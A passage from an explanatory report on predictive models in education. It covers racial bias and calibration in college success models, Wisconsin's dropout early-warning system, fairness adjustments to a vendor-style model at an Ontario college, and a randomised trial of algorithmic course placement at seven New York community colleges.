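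A larger share of Black students have low scores, so a cut-off identifies a larger share of the Black students who will not earn a degree. But a Black student just above the cut-off is at greater risk than a white student with the same score. Bird and colleagues give priority to calibration because a college with limited tutoring has to decide which students near the cut-off should get it.

The national audit shows a similar pattern. Based on its published rates, about 47% of the white students whom the random forest predicted to fail would graduate, compared with 26% of the Black students predicted to fail. The model's predictions of failure were therefore correct more often for Black students, even though it wrongly predicted failure for a larger share of Black graduates than of white graduates.

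### Why the models fit some groups less well

Bird and colleagues tested several explanations for the bias. One was that the models learn mostly from white students, but training on equal numbers of Black and non-Black students did not reduce the bias, consistent with the weak effect of reweighting in the national audit. Another was that Black and white students choose different courses and programmes, so success means different things for each group. But separate models for the five most popular courses and the five most popular programmes were generally no less biased.

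The evidence better supported a third explanation, that the college has less information about some students. A model has no college grades to use for a first-term student, and Black students in the test data were 17% to 25% more likely than white students to have enrolled for only one term. The bias was more than twice as large among first-term students as among returning students.

Missing information can cause this bias. Overall, 75.6% of the course enrolments were successful, so a model with no information about new students would give each of them a score of 75.6%. That is about 6 points too high for the average Black student and 4 points too low for the average white student. As students earn grades, the model can use those instead of the overall rate.

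The available inputs may also be less predictive for Black students. When the researchers fitted a separate model for each group, the degree model fitted white students better on all three measures, and the course model did so on two. Gándara and Anahideh suggest that such differences arise because entrance tests predict college performance better for white and Asian students than for Black and Hispanic students, and because colleges rarely have data on factors that may matter more for Black and Hispanic students, such as campus climate and family support. Neither audit measured these factors, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

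### Whether more data would help

Bird and colleagues recommend adding high-school transcripts, student surveys or activity on the college's online learning platform. The few studies that have tried something similar have had discouraging results. In *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues predicted which of 2,457 new students at a private Japanese university would have a first-term grade average below 2.0. Their model, which used only data available when students arrived, was less accurate for groups at higher risk. It also underestimated the risk for students in those groups who otherwise appeared to be at low risk, much as the Virginia models did for new Black students.

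The university also tested students in their first month on 33 skills, such as teamwork and problem-solving. Adding these scores made the model slightly more accurate for both higher-risk and lower-risk students but did not narrow the gap. Yanagiura and colleagues cite an American study of introductory science courses in which neither survey answers nor data from the learning platform made grade predictions fairer.

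*Big Data on Campus* (Bird, Castleman and colleagues, 2021) found that models are more accurate when they use a student's results from each term than when they use running totals alone. It also found that different models could give the same student quite different risk predictions, so a student's chance of getting help may depend on which model the college chooses.

### The dispute over demographic inputs

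Kleinberg and colleagues argued for giving an admissions model the applicant's race. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) tested a similar argument for models of enrolled students, using data from a large public university. They predicted which students would not return after a year, with and without four inputs: gender, minority status, financial need and whether the student's parents had attended college. For students on campus, accuracy was 83.9% with or without them, and predicting that everyone would return would have been 83.1% accurate. For online students, accuracy was 75.8% with the four inputs and 75.6% without. The gaps in error rates between groups did not change significantly either.

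Yu and colleagues still favour including the inputs, arguing that leaving them out can amount to a "colorblind" approach that ignores inequality. They also found that including the inputs moved disadvantaged students slightly down the risk ranking. Among 14,275 students on campus, those who were the first in their family to attend college moved down by an average of 62 places, and the others moved up by 27.

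Whether this shift is fairer depends on what the college does with the ranking. Yu and colleagues treat a lower risk score as a benefit, which makes sense if a high score carries a stigma. But first-generation students dropped out more often, at 17.9% compared with 13.5%. If the college contacts students at the top of the list, moving first-generation students down means fewer of them get help.

Baker and colleagues argue against routinely using demographic inputs, mainly for practical reasons. An adviser can respond to absences or late assignments but can't change a student's race, and a model that relies on race may give less weight to the problems an adviser could address. If the college improves its support for Black students, the model will continue to treat their race as a risk factor until someone retrains it.

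They also worry about biased labels. In one study they describe, knowing students' race improved predictions of course grades because students from a disadvantaged group received lower grades than others with identical assignment marks and participation. Telling those instructors that the group is at risk could reinforce the bias. Demographic inputs can also harm students from advantaged groups, because a wealthy white student who is failing may get a reassuring score. The demographic categories are also broad. In Seattle's schools, nearly 40% of pupils recorded as Black speak a language other than English at home.

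Baker and colleagues recommend that colleges collect demographic data and use it to check models for bias, but not to make predictions. In response to the charge that this is colour-blind, they say that staff who see race listed as a risk factor may blame a student's culture and overlook what the college is doing wrong.

As with GRADE, other inputs can still reveal a student's background. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) lists postal code, first language and funding source. Baker and colleagues would exclude an input that predicts the outcome only because it stands in for a demographic characteristic, but would keep one that matters in its own right, such as absences, even if poverty makes absences more common. Some inputs stand in for a demographic characteristic and also matter in their own right, so developers have to judge each case.

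Experiments that add or remove demographic inputs have mostly found small effects:

- Tang, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Predictive Models of Student Success with a Multiverse Analysis*, built 6,912 versions of a model that predicted whether first-year students would re-enrol. Including race made no difference to accuracy, and leaving it out slightly narrowed the racial gaps in error rates in some versions. About 98% of students re-enrolled, however, so part of each gap rests on very few students.
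- *Should Learning Analytics Models Include Sensitive Attributes?* found marginal effects on both accuracy and fairness in dropout data from an Australian university. The effect depended on how closely the input was related to dropping out.
- *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts* found that the effect varied between models and between ranges of scores.

In Virginia, adding race as an input reduced bias in the course model with no loss of accuracy, but slightly increased bias in the degree model. Black students were less likely to complete a course than white students with the same record, so including race lowered their predicted chances and the course model flagged more of them. In the degree model, race added almost no predictive information beyond the other inputs.

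Baker and colleagues suggest that Kleinberg and colleagues found a larger benefit from including race partly because they had fewer other inputs. That fits the results of Yu and colleagues, whose model had a full term of college grades, but not those of the Virginia course model, which had 287 inputs and still improved. A college therefore can't tell from published studies whether including race would improve its own model, and has to test the model with and without it.

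### When a score denies a place and when it directs help

If a college used a model like the one in the national audit to decide admissions, it would reject about a fifth of the Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated, compared with 12% of their white counterparts and 6% of their Asian counterparts. If it used the model to offer tutoring instead, the graduates it misjudged would get help they didn't need, while about two thirds of the white students who went on to leave without a degree would get none.

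Giving students help they don't need can still harm them. Gándara and colleagues warn that staff may start to treat Black and Hispanic students as likely to fail. If advisers use the predictions to recommend courses or majors, they may steer these students towards easier ones.

The Virginia degree model also overestimated Black students with high scores, who completed degrees less often than white students with the same scores. Bird and colleagues point out that this bias would favour Black students if a college used the scores to award honours places or extra financial aid. Among students with low scores, where the scores are used to decide who gets tutoring, the same kind of overestimate makes Black students less likely to be offered help.

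## Early-warning systems in Wisconsin schools and an Ontario college

Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 to raise graduation rates and narrow the gaps between groups. Unlike the models in the graduation audits, which researchers had built themselves, this system was used in the state's public schools for about a decade, long enough to compare its scores with what happened to the pupils. About 90% of Wisconsin's pupils finish high school on time, but in 2019–20 the rate was over 94% for white pupils and 75% for Black pupils.

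### How Wisconsin's system worked

The system gave each pupil in the years around the start of high school a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of graduating within four years of entering high school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the main inputs as attendance, suspensions, changes of school and state test results from the previous year. The model also used the pupil's school and demographic characteristics. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* and counted more than 40 inputs, including race, gender and family income.

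Every year, the department trained a new model for each grade on the five latest cohorts with known outcomes. Because eighth-graders take years to graduate, the training data were always somewhat old. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 used data from pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

The department then sorted pupils into three risk categories, using a cut-off of 78.5 and a margin of error of about 3 points for nearly everyone. Schools saw the categories as colours next to pupils' names, according to The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023).

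| Category | Approximate score | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (red) | Below 75.5 | 11% | Just under 70% |
| Moderate risk (yellow) | 75.5 to 81.5 | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk (green) | Above 81.5 | 83% | Nearly 97% |

School counsellors mainly used the predictions to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The department recommended starting with the high-risk group but did not require it, and schools could choose their own cut-off. About two thirds of districts logged in at least once a year. The department published a guide and helped organise training, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it never prescribed what schools should do about a score, and nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received.

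### False alarms and missed pupils

Perdomo and colleagues compared the system's scores for roughly 215,000 eighth-graders with the pupils' later outcomes. In a random pair of pupils, one who graduated on time and one who did not, the system gave the on-time graduate the higher score 80% of the time.

The Markup says the predictions were wrong nearly three quarters of the time. This can only refer to the high-risk predictions, since nearly all pupils in the green category graduated. In the evaluation, just under 70% of high-risk pupils graduated on time, which is close to The Markup's figure. The red label was still informative, because pupils who received it failed to graduate on time about ten times as often as those in the green category. The figures in the table imply that they also made up roughly half of all pupils who did not graduate on time. Because most pupils in Wisconsin graduate,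 a group can include half of those who don't and still consist mainly of false alarms.

The Markup also reports that the system was wrong at significantly higher rates for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white pupils. The evaluation seems to show the opposite. The scores understated everyone's chances of graduating on time, but especially those of white pupils. The department had told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar pupils had graduated on time. But 80% of non-white pupils with a score near 60 graduated on time, as did 80% of white pupils with a score of about 35. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore have helped white pupils before non-white pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

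Both findings can be true because the groups graduate at different rates. As in the national audit of graduation models, false alarms can affect a larger share of Black graduates than white graduates even if flags are more often correct for Black pupils. If a flag brings tutoring, the more serious problem is that Black pupils must be at higher risk of not graduating than white pupils to get the same score, but the false alarms are worse if a flag mainly lowers teachers' expectations.

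Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black pupils at a high school near Milwaukee, learned about the system only when a reporter contacted them. Newton wrote in The Markup that the words "high risk" do not motivate pupils to graduate. Townsend thought the state should use its statistics to improve schools in high-risk areas, like the ones she had attended in Milwaukee, instead of labelling children.

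### Whether a flag helped pupils graduate

If a warning works, the flagged pupil gets help and graduates, so the prediction turns out to be wrong. To see whether this happened, Perdomo and colleagues used the cut-off between the high-risk and moderate categories as a natural experiment. A pupil whose score plus the margin of error came to 78.4 was labelled high-risk, while one at 78.6 was labelled moderate. Such pupils are otherwise nearly identical, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would show the effect of the label.

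| Change of category | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

An effect of 5 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect, even though the researchers included only districts that had logged in to the system.

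The estimates apply to pupils near a cut-off, most of whom were going to graduate anyway, so they are little guide to whether a flag helped a pupil with a score of 30. Schools that chose their own cut-off, or looked at the scores instead of the colours, may also have treated pupils on both sides of 78.5 alike, in which case this method would miss any benefit from the scores. A second test, for any broader influence of the scores on graduation, was also inconclusive.

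### Targeting schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores to decide where to send help. They trained two models on about 160,000 pupils and tested them on another 40,000. One used all the available data on each pupil and their surroundings. The other used only facts about schools and districts, such as school size, average mathematics scores, spending and local income, so it could not distinguish between classmates.

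| The 11% of pupils with the lowest scores | Model with individual data | Model with school and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The individual model was better at finding pupils who would not graduate, but the researchers argue that this advantage makes no practical difference. Each model selected about 4,400 of the 40,000 test pupils. If help raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping either group would produce about 220 more graduates. Only pupils whose chance was already above 95% would gain less than 5 points, and neither model selected many of them.

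This argument assumes that help raises every pupil's chance of graduating by the same number of percentage points. If help instead enabled one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate to do so, the individual model would produce about 215 more graduates and the school-level model about 175. The researchers found no sign that the effect of a flag differed between groups of pupils, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference. Help could also have a larger effect on the pupils selected by the school-level model, who had better attendance and test scores and so may have needed less help to graduate.

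School data work so well in Wisconsin because the state's districts are heavily segregated by income. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of pupils who leave without a diploma. In those five schools, over two thirds of pupils are Black or Hispanic and over 90% qualify for free or cheaper lunches. A state that targets schools can also pay for improvements that flagging individual pupils cannot provide, such as smaller classes. But this approach misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the test pupils had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but were not selected by the school-level model.

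Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying these results to places with a different social geography, such as New York City. The results apply even less directly to a single college, because all its students attend the same institution. A college would have to look for similar concentrations of failure in particular courses or programmes.

Wisconsin withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, after The Markup's investigation. In a letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction said it was pausing the system to explore tools that meet schools' current needs. The letter did not mention the criticism. On its website, the department still says it is evaluating the system's future and advises schools to use local data in the meantime.

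### What a college can change in a vendor's system

Wisconsin's education department ran its own models, so it could have corrected the scores for each group. Colleges rarely build their own early-warning systems. *Fairness Theatre*, a 2026 study by McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, describes two kinds they buy. With a ready-made platform such as EAB's Navigate360 or Civitas Learning, the vendor delivers predictions and the college takes no part in building the model. With an automated machine-learning platform such as DataRobot, the college supplies its data and the software chooses and fits the model.

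In both cases, the contract generally prevents the college from inspecting or changing the model. The college can change the data it sends in, but it can't predict how this will change the scores. It can also adjust the scores afterwards, for example by using a different cut-off for one group. Advisers work from the resulting list and rarely know why a student is on it.

McConvey and colleagues studied a public college in Ontario that uses the second kind of product. Over about a decade, public money fell from 54% to 32% of Ontario colleges' funding, and the colleges came to rely on student fees, especially from international students. They therefore have a financial as well as an educational reason to keep students enrolled.

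The researchers could not experiment on the college's own system, so they built a substitute of the same general type from 168,550 records of first-semester students. It used 46 facts available at enrolment to predict whether a student would complete the programme in the time allowed. They treated the finished model as if a contract had locked it, and tried six published methods for making its predictions fairer:

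- GetFair searches for a single new cut-off that balances fairness against accuracy.
- Decoupled classifiers adjust the scores separately for each group.
- The reject option changes only uncertain predictions, here those between 40% and 60%. It predicts success for students in a group marked as disadvantaged and failure for everyone else.
- Modification with bias scores reverses predictions according to a number that combines the student's likely group with the model's confidence.
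- Bias mitigation uses a second model to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and replaces some of the predictions that seem biased.
- Group-balanced conformal prediction gives each group its own cut-off, so that the same share of every group is predicted to succeed. The researchers set this share at half.

A seventh method, xOrder, was unusable because it can compare only two groups at a time and would have taken months of computation for this college's domestic and international students.

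### Who gained and who lost

McConvey and colleagues measured statistical parity, equal error rates and a weaker condition called equal opportunity, which covers only students who complete their programmes. They tested each method on 42,138 students, divided by age, gender and residency. The table shows the results for domestic and international students. Students who did not complete their programmes count as missed if the model predicted success.

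| Method | Predictions changed | Non-completers missed: domestic | Non-completers missed: international | Completers flagged: domestic | Completers flagged: international |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 44% | 56% | 8% | 2% |
| GetFair | 942 | 50% | 56% | 5% | 2% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 0 | 44% | 56% | 8% | 2% |
| Reject option | 1,141 | 38% | 58% | 12% | 2% |
| Modification with bias scores | 76 | 44% | 55% | 8% | 2% |
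| Bias mitigation | 706 | 44% | 77% | 8% | 1% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | 15,485 | 16% | 9% | 37% | 50% |

Before any adjustment, the model predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic students. International students did complete more often (the error rates imply about 84% compared with 66%), but the model overestimated their success and missed more than half of those who did not complete. It also missed about two thirds of the students over 35 who did not complete, compared with 43% of those under 25.

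Group-balanced conformal prediction came closest to equal rates of predicted success, but it flagged half of the students. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 people in the first weeks of term. So many students were flagged because of the chosen target, not because of statistical parity itself. The unadjusted model predicted success for 82% of all students, so a target of 82% in each group would have equalised the rates without lengthening the advisers' list.

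For gender, modification with bias scores nearly achieved equal opportunity, correctly predicting success for 99.8% of the women who completed their programmes and 99.5% of the men who did. But it did so by predicting success for almost everyone. The share of non-completers wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. The published rates imply that about 3,400 of the 4,842 students whose predictions changed did not complete their programmes. This is the clearest case of what the researchers call "fairness theatre", in which a measure on the college's dashboard improves while the students' situation stays the same or gets worse.

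None of the methods reliably helped students whose gender the college recorded as unknown, a category that includes both non-binary students and students with missing data. The test set had only 42 of these students. The unadjusted model correctly predicted success for 12 of the 18 who completed, a much lower share than for men or women, but with so few students the true share could be anywhere from 43% to 88%.

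### Why two methods favoured the group already ahead

The reject option and bias mitigation both require one group to be designated as disadvantaged, and the researchers' versions designated the smallest. For age and gender, that group also had the lowest rate of predicted success. For residency, the smallest group was international students, who already had a higher rate of predicted success, so both methods raised their predictions further and widened the gap.

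In an early-warning system, students with more favorable predictions get less help. Bias mitigation changed the predictions for 706 students, all of them international students who moved from "at risk" to "on track". Judging by the published rates, about four in five of them did not complete. The reject option also widened the gap, mainly by flagging more domestic students. The wider gap is worse by statistical parity, but the extra flags meant that advisers would have missed 38% of struggling domestic students instead of 44%.

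The researchers then ran both methods again, this time marking the group with the lowest rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. The reject option now cut the gap from 16 to 9 percentage points but missed half of the struggling domestic students. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because the researchers' version works only on minorities.

McConvey and colleagues argue that vendors' contracts leave colleges unable to detect such mistakes. This seems too pessimistic, since their own check needed only the scores and each student's group, which the college has. But the college can't find out why the model overrates some international students or correct the cause. The researchers who tested mitigations on the national survey were better able to do so because they could retrain the models.

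The study tested methods under simulated contract terms at one college, and the researchers could not check whether their substitute model's predictions resemble the real system's. They expect the general patterns, but not the exact error rates, to recur elsewhere. Commercial systems often update their predictions during the term, when grades and attendance are available, while this model had only enrolment data. The college's records also count students who transfer elsewhere as failures, and they contain no data on race or disability and no reliable data on income. The researchers chose the rule about the smallest group for their adaptations, so a college that specified the disadvantaged group itself could get different results.

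### Trials of alerts and advising

Which students appear on an adviser's list matters only if being on it helps them. Trials in American high schools give some reason to think it does. In 2014, the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to adopt an early-warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) also reports that fewer pupils failed courses, while Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on suspensions or on the share of pupils with low grade averages. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial was long enough to show whether more pupils graduated.

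*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (2021) describes the most direct test of prediction at a college. In this experiment at a large Dutch university, student counsellors received information about individual students' risk. The system accurately identified students at risk, but counselling with its help neither reduced first-year dropout nor improved academic performance. The study suggests that counsellors may also need advice on how to help the students the system identifies.

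A much larger American trial tested alerts together with more advising. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports the results after six years. Eleven public universities randomly assigned about 10,500 students, all from low-income families or the first in their family to attend college, to one of two groups. Half received their university's usual advising. The others also had a dedicated adviser, usually with no more than 150 students, who helped them plan their degree and contacted them when an alert suggested a problem. A system that analysed student data produced some of the alerts.

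After six years, 70% of each group had graduated. The extra advising had ended after three years at ten of the universities, some never provided all of its parts, and the pandemic disrupted the rest of the students' time at college. These problems may explain the lack of an effect, but other colleges could expect them too.

Georgia State University led the project and was the only university to continue for all six years. There, 68% of students with the extra advising graduated, compared with 61% of the others. Nearly all of the gain was among Black students, whose graduation rate was 70% with the extra advising and 55% without it. For other students, the rates were 69% and 68%. Black students also had relatively more contact with the advisers, although Georgia State's alerts did not use race.

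Georgia State's result is encouraging but needs confirmation. The researchers tested two outcomes at each of 11 universities and counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time. With 22 tests, one would expect about two significant results by chance. They found two, Georgia State's and a negative one at the University of California, Riverside, where students with the extra advising were 5 points less likely to have graduated or still be enrolled. But Georgia State's effect was well within the threshold, and its programme was the longest, so it makes sense that it would work best.

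Even if the gain at Georgia State is real, predictions may not have caused it. The students had a new adviser, a degree plan and alerts together, and the trial had no group with the adviser but without the alerts. A college therefore can't use the trial to estimate how much it would gain by buying a product such as Navigate360 without changing its advisers' caseloads.

*Intensive advising significantly increases bachelor's degree attainment among lower-income students* (2025), a post on the blog Education Research Report, summarises a randomised trial at several sites that offered advice during both high school and college. Advised students were more likely to earn a bachelor's degree, mainly because they had enrolled at better colleges. An early-warning system for students already in college starts too late to influence where they enrol.

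## A randomised trial of algorithmic course placement at seven colleges

A trial of course placement at seven community colleges in New York changed only the rule for deciding which courses students could take. It therefore came closer to isolating the effect of predictions than the large American trial of alerts and advising, which also added extra advisers.

Community colleges typically admit anyone with a high-school diploma. Nearly all of them use placement tests, alone or with other information, to decide who is ready for college-level mathematics and English, according to CAPR's *Who Should Take College-Level Courses?*. Students who score below the cut-off must first take a remedial course, for which they pay tuition but earn no credit towards a degree. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024) tested whether an algorithm could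 place students better than ACCUPLACER, the most widely used placement test in the United States.

### How the algorithm placed students

The researchers built separate models for each college and subject to predict whether a student would earn a C or better in the first college-level course. The main inputs were high-school grades, placement test scores, years since leaving school, and whether the student had a standard diploma or a GED (an equivalent certificate). The models did not use race, sex or income.

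The colleges' placement software could handle only simple rules, so each model was a weighted sum. Leaving out the terms for missing data, a typical mathematics model was roughly:

predicted chance = −2.30 + 0.030 × grade average + 0.004 × algebra score + 0.020 × years since school − 0.19 if the student has a GED

A recent graduate with a standard diploma, a grade average of 85 out of 100 and an algebra score of 50 would have a predicted 45% chance of success. Another with the same type of diploma, an average of 75 and an algebra score of 90 would have a predicted 31% chance. The algorithm would therefore rank the first student higher, despite the lower test score.

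The predictions were still rough. Mathematics test scores alone explained about 10% of the variation in who passed, and English test scores less than 1%. High-school grades typically explained another 10% in each subject.

Teachers in each department chose the cut-off. The researchers gave them a spreadsheet like this invented example for English:

| Lowest predicted chance accepted | Students placed in the college-level course | Expected pass rate |
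|---|---|---|
| Existing test | 40% | 60% |
| 45% | 75% | 60% |
| 55% | 60% | 65% |
| 65% | 20% | 70% |

The pass rate is higher than the cut-off because most students admitted to the course have a better chance of passing than the minimum. Bergman and colleagues say that teachers chose cut-offs that kept pass rates at their past level. Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan (2023), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment*, add that some instead kept the share of students placed in college-level courses similar. The mathematics cut-offs ranged from 26% to 73%. A student with a 50% chance of passing would have been placed in college-level mathematics at three of the five colleges that used the algorithm for that subject, and in a remedial course at the other two.

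### Placement, pass rates and credits

The trial covered 12,526 students who entered between 2016 and 2018. When they took the placement test, a computer randomly assigned 6,393 of them to the algorithm and 6,133 to the test alone. Neither students nor instructors knew who was in which group.

| First term | Test alone | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in college-level mathematics | 37.6% | +6.6 points |
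| Took it | 28.0% | +2.6 points |
| Passed it | 15.5% | +1.9 points |
| Placed in college-level English | 49.2% | +32.2 points |
| Took it | 47.1% | +13.6 points |
| Passed it | 29.2% | +7.0 points |

In English, the algorithm gave 3,136 students a higher placement than the test would have and 367 a lower one. In mathematics, it moved 988 up and 491 down.

Bergman and colleagues report that pass rates did not fall. Across all college-level courses, students passed 63% of the credits they attempted under the algorithm and 64% under the test. In first-term English, however, the pass rate dropped slightly, from 62% to 60%. The figures in the table imply that this was because only about half of the additional students passed.

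The algorithm did better than the test where the two disagreed. Students whom only the algorithm would have placed in college-level mathematics passed 50% of the credits they attempted in the subject, compared with 40% for students whom only the test would have placed there. In English, the figures were 53% and 41%.

Students placed by the algorithm attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits, a reduction of almost a third. They earned about 0.6 more college credits on average, though this estimate is only weakly significant. The gain was clearer among students placed in both subjects, at 1.3 credits.

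### Results by race, sex and income

The next table shows the share of each group placed in college-level courses. Each figure for the algorithm is the rate under the test plus the algorithm's estimated effect. Pell Grants are federal grants for students from low-income families.

| Group | Mathematics: test | Mathematics: algorithm | English: test | English: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40% | 51% | 54% | 84% |
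| Black | 29% | 34% | 37% | 76% |
| Hispanic | 42% | 45% | 51% | 81% |
| Men | 43% | 44% | 49% | 81% |
| Women | 34% | 48% | 49% | 83% |
| Pell Grant | 33% | 39% | 48% | 77% |
| No Pell Grant | 41% | 49% | 50% | 85% |

The algorithm halved the gap between Black and white students in English and moved women ahead of men in mathematics. But Hispanic students gained less than white students in mathematics. Students with Pell Grants gained less than others in both subjects, though they had a larger reduction in remedial credits. Pass rates changed little in any group.

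Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez (2021) adjusted for having made 16 group comparisons. However, they registered the trial only after they had results, so readers cannot check which comparisons they had planned.

### Separating discrimination from preparation

A placement gap between two groups may mean that the test is unfair or that one group is less prepared. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared students who would have had the same result in the college-level course:

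discrimination = (share who would pass × placement gap among them) + (share who would not pass × placement gap among them)

Suppose 60% of all students would pass. Among those who would, the college places 80% of white students and 65% of Black students in the course. Among those who would not, it places 50% of white students and 40% of Black students. The measure is then 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 percentage points. It is zero if both groups have the same error rates, but it can also be zero if gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

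Normally, a college cannot calculate this because it never learns how students in remedial courses would have done in the college-level one. The trial largely solved the problem at one college, where 99% of students qualified for college-level English under at least one of the two systems, and 93% qualified for college-level mathematics. Because students were randomly assigned to a system, the researchers could observe how a random sample of nearly all of them did in the college-level courses. They calculated the measure twice, assuming first that all the remaining students would pass and then that none would.

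The table shows how many percentage points less likely each group was to be placed in the college-level course than white students, or than men, with the same result.

| Group | Mathematics: test | Mathematics: algorithm | English: test | English: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black students | 15 to 19 | 6 to 7 | 21 | About 0 |
| Hispanic students | 14 to 15 | 1 to 2 | 13 | 0 |
| Women | 13 to 14 | 2 | −3 | About 0 |

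Under the test, the rate of placement in college-level mathematics was 18 percentage points lower for Black students than for white students. Among students with the same course result, the gap was still at least 15 points, so Bergman and colleagues attribute most of it to discrimination by the test. Under the algorithm, the only statistically significant gap was between Black and white students in mathematics.

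There are two reasons to interpret the test's gap cautiously. Students with the same result did not necessarily have the same preparation, since some well-prepared students fail and some poorly prepared ones pass. Also, when groups have different pass rates, even a calibrated score will usually show a gap on this measure, so part of the test's gap may come from imprecision combined with those unequal rates. The calibrated graduation model used earlier to illustrate Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, for example, would have a gap of 22 points.

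The algorithm was also more lenient than the old test. The zeros in English imply that it placed practically every student at this college in the college-level course, and a rule that lets everyone in cannot produce a gap. A lower cut-off on the old test would have narrowed the gap too. To find out whether the algorithm was also fairer, the researchers would have to compare the two systems at the same placement rate.

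### The size of the selective labels problem

The researchers had to train their algorithms on past students who had gone straight into college-level courses, so the training data had selective labels. To measure the effect, they used the trial's results from the same college to fit two new models for each subject. One used only students whom the test would have placed in the college-level course, to mimic a college's ordinary records. The other used students regardless of where the test would have placed them. The researchers then tested both models on students whose data they had not used to fit either one.

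They measured error as the average squared difference between the prediction and the result. When a model gives a student an 80% chance of passing, the error is 0.04 if the student passes and 0.64 if not.

| Model fitted to | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Students the test would have let in | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Students regardless of test placement | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Selective labels nearly doubled the error in English but barely changed it in mathematics. Predicting a 50% chance for every student would produce an error of 0.25. The English model fitted to the filtered sample did worse than that, and the other three models did only slightly better. The two English models often disagreed about the same student (their predictions had a correlation of 0.22), while the two mathematics models nearly always agreed (0.94).

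One likely reason is that mathematics tests and courses cover similar material everywhere, whereas English courses vary more. If students with higher mathematics scores are more likely to pass across the whole score range, a model can learn this from high scorers and apply it to low scorers. English scores are weak predictors of who will pass, so a pattern among high scorers may not hold for other students. The smaller English sample may also have contributed. The English comparison had 903 students, against 1,560 in mathematics, and the model fitted to the filtered sample used even fewer.

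### Nine terms later

Kopko and colleagues followed the students for up to four and a half years, using a slightly different sample of 12,796. The algorithm's effect on completing college-level English with at least a C shrank from 6.6 percentage points in the first term to 2.1 in the ninth. By then, 53% of the algorithm group and 51% of the test group had done so. In mathematics, there was no statistically significant gain after the first term. In both groups, 21% of students had earned a certificate or degree. Gaps between demographic groups had not detectably narrowed or widened.

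These averages include many students whom both systems would have placed in the same course. Among students for whom the systems disagreed, the effects on completing the college-level course by the ninth term were larger:

| Change made by the algorithm | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| From remedial to college-level | +8 points | +7 points |
| From college-level to remedial | −5 points | −7 points |

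Students the algorithm moved down did worse than similar students who went straight into the college-level course. If the algorithm had helped by matching students to the right course, the students it moved down should have benefited too. Kopko and colleagues conclude that the gains probably came more from wider access to college-level courses than from accurate placement.

The researchers attribute the more lasting effect in English to lower cut-offs, but their figures don't support this if "lower" refers to the predicted chance of passing. At four of the five colleges that set cut-offs for both subjects, the English cut-off was at least as high as the mathematics one. A better explanation is that the English test had been keeping out far more students with a reasonable chance of passing.

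Bergman and colleagues also estimated that only 10% of students would earn more credits by starting in a remedial course in mathematics, and only 6% in English. The students predicted to benefit from remedial mathematics had better school grades and algebra scores than the rest, so a low chance of passing is a poor guide to who needs a remedial course.

### What carries over to admissions

A wrong placement delays students but doesn't exclude them. Of the students whom the test placed in remedial English but the algorithm would have placed in the college-level course, 64% still took the college-level course within nine terms. A rejected applicant has no such route into the same college. Colleges can also correct a placement model sooner, because they see grades after one term instead of waiting years for graduation.

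The gains from leniency don't carry over to selective colleges. The seven colleges could let more students into college-level courses by reassigning instructors from remedial ones, but a college with a fixed number of places must reject another applicant for each extra one it accepts.

The trial's comparison was also weak, because the algorithm outperformed only a single test. Institutions often use admissions models alongside people who read the whole application, as does the one described in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). The trial provides no evidence that an algorithm can judge applicants better than those readers.

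Selective labels are probably a harder problem in admissions than in course placement. In the trial, recorded test scores had determined who entered the college-level course, so the researchers knew how the sample had been filtered. Admissions readers also respond to letters and essays that may not be in a model's data. Researchers would also learn less from random assignment in admissions. If a college admits 10% of its applicants, they could learn from two ranking systems how at most 20% of applicants would do.

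A selective college could still compare cases in which two systems disagree, as the trial did. It could randomly choose which of two rankings to follow for each group of applications, then compare the later grades of students whom only one ranking would have admitted.

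## Whether predictions should inform or replace human reviewers

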